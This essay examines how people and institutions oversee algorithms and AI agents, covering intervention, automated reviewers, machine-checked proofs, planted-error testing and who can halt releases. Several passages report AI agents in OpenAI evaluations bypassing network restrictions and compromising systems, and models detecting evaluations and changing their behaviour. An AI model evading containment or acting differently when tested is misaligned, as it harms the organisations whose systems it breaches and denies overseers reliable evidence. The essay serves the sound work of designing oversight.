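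Stopping an agent should not disrupt its work so much that people hesitate to do it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes intervention as a temporary exception after which the system resumes its work. A driver whose car is parking itself might pause it while small children walk past, then let it continue. Similarly, the programmer should be able to correct one assumption about wages without making the agent start again.

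Automated reviewers can do part of the remaining work. If Claude Code's reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Knight Capital had no such rule for escalation. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, Claude Code's reviewer missed 17 per cent, or about nine. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic says that automated approval should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

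An AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both use similar models. Zhu and Cai warn of correlated failures when several agents work together. If an agent overlooks one error in ten and an independent reviewer overlooks one in ten of those, one error in a hundred gets through. But if both misread the housing rules in the same way, the reviewer catches none of those errors, and its approval may make the programmer more confident than she should be.

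Tests have a similar weakness. Suppose the agent fixes the wage error by dividing income by two for everyone who is not paid weekly. The tests cover only weekly and fortnightly wages, so they all pass. But the new version doubles the income of claimants paid every four weeks, which the old program had calculated correctly.

The programmer can catch this without reading the code. She runs the old and new versions on the same 10,000 claimants and counts the payments that change. She knows that 1,200 of them are paid fortnightly, so when 1,350 payments change, she has 150 to explain. She looks at a few of these and finds the four-week wages. She needs to understand the benefit, know what should have changed and have time to investigate the difference, much more than she needs to know the program.

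### What a computer-checked proof leaves to a person

Mathematics is the clearest case where machine checking can replace a person's understanding of the work. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step against the rules of logic. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The original proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to reduce it to 76,000, as thezvi reports in *AI #196*.

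At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 6,000 eight-hour days to read the original proof and 26 to read the shorter version. Neither reading would be as reliable as the computer's check. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof and examine the statement it proves.

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part 1/2. A mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement matches this exactly, that its definitions have their usual meaning, and that the proof does not rely on an unproved assumption. If the statement covered only zeros up to a certain height, for example, Lean would accept a correct proof of a much weaker theorem. But the statement is short and famous, so many people can check it independently.

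This counts against requiring every overseer to be able to do the work unaided. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, uses the test of whether the overseer could still do the job without AI. No mathematician could have proved the Riemann hypothesis alone on request, yet a mathematician can establish that this proof succeeds. The checker takes over most of verification, one of Lin and colleagues' three capacities, and makes another, reconstruction, unnecessary for deciding whether the result is true. Mathematicians who want to learn why it is true still have to understand the argument.

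### Work without a formal specification

Programmers can use the same method when they can state precisely what a program must do. The benefits office could specify that weekly income is the fortnightly wage divided by two, and have a computer prove that the program follows this rule. The proof would cover every possible wage, whereas tests check only selected cases. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, notes that this depends on people being able to specify the properties that matter.

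A specification for the whole housing benefit would have to cover every pay pattern, exemption and deduction, so it might be nearly as long as the program and just as easy to get wrong. Checking is efficient in mathematics because a reviewer can read a few lines of statement instead of thousands of lines of proof. If the specification's author forgot people who are paid every four weeks, the program could be proved to match it and still calculate their benefit wrongly. A proof would also not reveal that an employer had reported the wrong wages or that a rule treated some families unfairly.

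A partial specification can still save a lot of work. The office might prove that no payment is negative and that nobody's payment falls when their rent rises, if nothing else changes. The programmer could then concentrate on what the proof leaves out, such as whether irregular overtime should count as income.

Other work has no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In both cases, judging the work required people who knew what good work looked like.

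Even excellent machine checks do not settle who is responsible for the result. Dykstra points out that a colleague who approves a change can be questioned and sanctioned, while an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility. People also tend to say when they are unsure, whereas current AI systems often sound equally confident whether or not they have good grounds.

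Dykstra's proposal requires the organisation to define what it understands and on what assumptions, keep evidence that others can inspect, name who is responsible, list what remains unknown, make sure people can act on this information, and update it as the system changes. It does not require anyone to understand the whole system. For the wage correction, the programmer could record that she compared old and new payments for weekly, fortnightly and four-weekly wages but did not check irregular overtime. Her manager could then decide whether to hold payments that involve overtime until someone has checked them.

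## Ben Green's proposal: make the institution prove that oversight works

Dykstra would have an organisation record who is responsible for a system and what that person understands about it. Green (2022) demands more of governments in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He argues that before a public agency uses an algorithm for an important decision, it should have to show evidence that its overseers can do what the law expects of them, and then win public approval.

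### What 41 policies expect of people

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. They take three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress that officials have discretion to depart from the algorithm. Ten of these concern American risk assessments, including Allegheny County's.
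- Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that the person can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and weighs all the relevant information.

He thinks all three fail. Restricting solely automated decisions has little effect on the most controversial government systems, because a person already makes the final decision. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently reject risk scores, often to detain defendants the tool recommended releasing, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Requiring overseers to understand the algorithm may not help either, since explanations can mislead them.

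The evidence about judges could also mean that those who detain people against the tool's advice are considering something the tool leaves out, though that would hardly explain the racial difference. Green mentions Allegheny's screeners, who compensated for many wrong scores, only as an exception. The later child-welfare trials, in which staff with access to risk scores achieved better results, suggest that his general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong. It works better as a default assumption that an agency has to disprove, which is how he uses it in his proposal.

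### How a reviewer can make a bad system acceptable

Green also argues that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody should use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can never change a sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether the score was accurate and fair enough to do so.

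Human review also gives leaders someone to blame. When Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose the system.

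Green adds that even perfect overseers could do harm if they made an unjust system harder to oppose. This objection is serious for mass surveillance, where accuracy is not the only concern, but weaker for a benefits office, where almost everyone wants the payments to be right.

### The case an agency would have to make

In the first stage of Green's proposal, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judged by rigorous tests, openness to inspection and what is at stake:

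| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely | People decide, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |

Calculating a housing payment from known wages requires little discretion, so a well-tested program could do it without an officer approving 400 results a day. The office could move that officer to decisions that require much more discretion, such as whether to excuse a late application from someone who was in hospital.

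If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well the two perform together. Green suggests quick laboratory experiments with laypeople, followed by experiments with practitioners and continued monitoring once the system is in use. He found in 2022 that no existing policy required such tests before deployment.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the system. Green models this stage on an ordinance on surveillance technology that Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted in 2018. It requires city departments to publish reports on a technology's proposed uses, effects and governance, discuss them at an open meeting and obtain the city council's approval. As Green describes it, the ordinance does not require evidence that human overseers can do their job.

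American regulation of medical devices comes closer to the first stage. Rost explains that manufacturers must show that a device is safe and effective, with evidence that any qualified person can review. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can later recall the device, but it relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports once a device is on the market.

### Why the institution still needs able people

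Institutional oversight changes who needs the four abilities, but somebody still needs them. The fault in Allegheny's tool arose when the tool fetched family records during live calls, so a test on correct historical data would have missed it. Monitoring could have caught the fault in time only if someone had recognised that too many families appeared to have no history and had the authority to suspend the scores.

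An institution can divide the work of oversight among several people, but they must pass reliable information to one another. The Post Office had the power to stop prosecutions, but it relied on Fujitsu's assurances that the system worked.

Green would still hold overseers partly responsible, but he would judge them by whether the agency should have used the algorithm and whether people could reasonably oversee it. Lin and colleagues similarly want accountability to depend on control.

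### What would count as evidence

Training certificates and approval rates do not show whether oversight works. An agency needs a test for each ability, and each test has a weakness:

| Ability | Possible test | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies | Plant errors in ordinary work and count how many the overseers catch | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
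| Challenging outputs | Have an expert recheck random samples of accepted and overridden outputs | The expert may make the same mistakes as the overseers |
| Recognising when to escalate | Plant one fault in several files and see whether anyone reports the pattern | Staff may be more alert if they suspect a test |
| Intervening before irreversible harm | Run an unannounced drill and time how long staff take to halt the system safely | A drill on a test copy removes the costs that make people hesitate |

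The tests must include enough planted errors to estimate detection rates with reasonable precision. If an officer catches 14 of 20, her estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. If she catches 140 of 200, the interval narrows to between 63 and 76 per cent. A small office could combine its officers' results to judge the process, though it would learn less about each officer.

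Counting overrides is not enough either, because a mistaken override makes a correct payment wrong. The office also has to recheck a sample of the payments the officer accepted to estimate how many errors she missed.

An agency has to meet an absolute standard as well as show that reviewers help, because even a large improvement may leave an unacceptable system. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. It sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes they did not check, and took money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not reply. An audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human review were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers may have prevented many false accusations, or they may have received different kinds of cases. Randomly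 assigning cases to human review could have shown which, but no result would have justified a process in which 44 per cent of accusations were false.

Laboratory results may also fail to carry over to real offices. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein criticises researchers for generalising from highly stylised experiments and for treating human oversight as if it were all the same. For example, he argues that a final decision-maker and a system operator have different relationships with the organisation that controls the system. This is a good reason to distrust experiments with laypeople, who have no caseload and no career at stake. Green uses those experiments only as a first step, but even practitioners in a laboratory don't face a manager who discourages overrides, as some Polish employment advisers did at work. Testing whether staff catch errors planted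 in their ordinary work gives better evidence, because they still have their usual manager and caseload.

### Who checks the checkers

An agency that has already chosen a system has an interest in passing its own tests. It might plant only obvious errors, or test its best officers on a quiet day, and city councillors who read the report may not notice.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking who pays the checkers and who can dismiss them. It cites NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software whose failure could endanger astronauts. The forensic accountants who investigated Horizon lacked this protection because the Post Office could dismiss them. Even an independent checker is of little use if it never acts. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its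 strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

If each checker needed another above it, the chain would never end, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that nobody can fully solve this problem. But an agency can make cheating harder by letting an outside body choose the planted errors and publish the results. Elected councillors can then decide how many wrong payments the city will tolerate, which requires less technical knowledge. Voters can remove councillors who choose badly.

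### People who are there for other reasons

Green mainly asks whether overseers improve decisions, but Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers may want a person in an automated process for nine reasons. The person may correct errors, take over in an emergency, justify decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear responsibility. The person may also show that something has been done about the risks, slow the process down, preserve a job, or help people use the system.

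The abilities an officer needs depend on her role. She must be able to change the result if her role is to correct errors, but to justify a decision she needs insight into how the system reached it, not necessarily the power to change it. An officer might therefore do badly on a test with planted errors and still help a family whose application the office has refused, if she can explain which wages the office counted so that the family can decide whether to appeal. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved, though the source of the data mattered far more.

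An agency could misuse the list to defend any reviewer. If she misses most errors, it can say that she was there to protect people's dignity. Crootof and colleagues recognise that people already disguise their reasons, as when professionals who want to keep their jobs claim that they are needed to correct errors. They want lawmakers, or at least the system's designers, to state the person's purpose in advance. This would strengthen Green's proposal, because the agency could then test whether the person serves that purpose. If the officer's purpose is to explain refusals, the office could ask families afterwards whether they can give the reason for their refusal and say what evidence would change it. An officer who does not understand the calculation would probably fail that test too.

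Crootof and colleagues also want lawmakers to regulate the whole system, including its screens and the organisation around it. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. The text showing which station was steering was so small that two helmsmen misread the situation, and better training for the captain would not have fixed that. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

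### The defence of procedure

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, accept much of this criticism but still defend human review as a procedure. They agree that human intervention has worked poorly as an individual right, but think its main value is making organisations answer for their decisions. An organisation required to involve a person must be able to show that the person's involvement is meaningful. It can do so through the impact assessments that data protection law already requires for risky uses of data. This resembles Green's first stage, but it relies on existing law and does not need a public vote.

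Records and reasons also let people without expertise question those who have it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* describes how American courts used them to review agencies whose science the courts could not redo. Records and reasons are also useful after a failure. Crootof and colleagues cite a report that Michigan reversed 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, which the state could hardly have done without records of whom it had accused and what it had taken.

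A right to be heard can be worth having even if it rarely changes a result. An official who expects to explain a refusal to the applicant may take more care beforehand, which would leave fewer mistakes for the hearing to correct. A hearing also lets people tell their side, which can make an unwelcome decision easier to accept. Lechterman adds that requiring organisations to explain themselves can help a society develop standards where it does not yet agree on any.

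But people can use a hearing only if they know about it. Michigan's questionnaires were supposed to give people a chance to respond, but many never saw them. Procedures also accumulate and slow agencies down. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, changing one number in an American air-quality standard took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Green proposes that federal agencies put their algorithms through the same kind of public comment process. If an agency had to repeat it for every small update, it might leave known errors uncorrected or submit the same report each time. Green limits his proposal to high-stakes uses, but it also needs a rule about which updates require a new review.

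### AI that helps people oversee officials

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes such a rule as part of a larger plan. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and any important enough change to the system would require a new public process. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI properly, not simply because it had expertise. American federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", so the plan would affect many decisions.

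Courts, legislators and the public would also use AI. During deliberations on a 1984 case about emissions, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." With AI, a judge could ask which assumptions the agency's conclusion depends on and find the evidence for each in a record of thousands of pages. In the benefits office, a councillor could have an AI system recalculate a year's payments and list every discrepancy. If checking becomes that easy, overseers can examine the substance of decisions, where they once could only confirm that the agency had followed the right steps.

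Current AI can search and summarise such records, but the paper treats direct verification of an agency's reasoning as more speculative. The councillor may also trust the AI too readily. As with machine checking of agents' work, the AI may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Above all, it needs the right information. An AI system with only Horizon's branch accounts would have found the same false shortfalls as the Post Office. It would have needed the counted cash, the delivery records and Fujitsu's error log to do better. The council should therefore test both its AI and its officers with planted errors.

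### When systems are more capable than their overseers

Green's proposal assumes that an agency can find out how trustworthy an algorithm is. Rost examined whether accountability weakens as AI systems become more capable than the people in charge of them. He compared six arrangements for governing AI, including an analogy with nuclear inspections, and rated the accountability of each on a four-point scale from strong to failing.

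Rost's ratings of oversight do not closely follow the capability of the systems. Rost rated the FDA's regulation of medical AI as strong, but the oversight of simple sentencing tools such as COMPAS as only "strained", partly because trade secrets prevented inspection. Voluntary commitments by the companies with the most capable models were rated "failing". Those companies also faced the weakest outside rules, so the comparison cannot show whether capability or poor institutions caused the failure. Rost acknowledges being the only rater.

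His distinction between understanding a system and having power over it is more useful. A regulator can order a company to shut down a system without understanding how it works. But to judge whether the system's reasons are good, the regulator has to understand them, which becomes harder as the system becomes more capable. Better laws can therefore preserve the ability to intervene for longer than the ability to challenge outputs.

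Testing may also become less reliable. Rost reports that advanced models can detect with nearly 80 per cent accuracy whether they are being evaluated, and that they adjust their behaviour. An agency could then approve a model that behaves well in tests but differently in use. Publishing the test results would not solve this, so agencies would have to rely more on monitoring after deployment and on limiting what the model can do.

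### Who can refuse a release

AI companies face the same question about their own decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop a model's training or release, rather than only recommend a delay. They would accept only an answer that included a named person, a date on which the arrangement took effect, a measurable result, and a stop that someone had used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never stopped a model's training or release should say so.

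They also propose counting the decisions that changed after someone objected. This is a better measure than the number of halted releases, because a company that listens early may seldom need to halt one. The count could still mislead if staff learned to raise trivial objections that managers could easily accept, so an outsider would have to read some of the records.

An incident at OpenAI shows why such a company also needs rules for escalation. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in its internal training and security evaluations bypassed network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Someone with the power to halt the evaluations could not have used that power well in May without being told what the traffic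 might mean.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but note that access does not include the power to stop anything, and they found no company that had said who outside the company holds that power. They ask companies to start by publishing who can make, challenge and override each important decision, which any company could do alone. Unlike the agencies in Green's proposal, a company that did this would not have to prove that these people can do the job or ask the public for permission, unless a contract or law required it.
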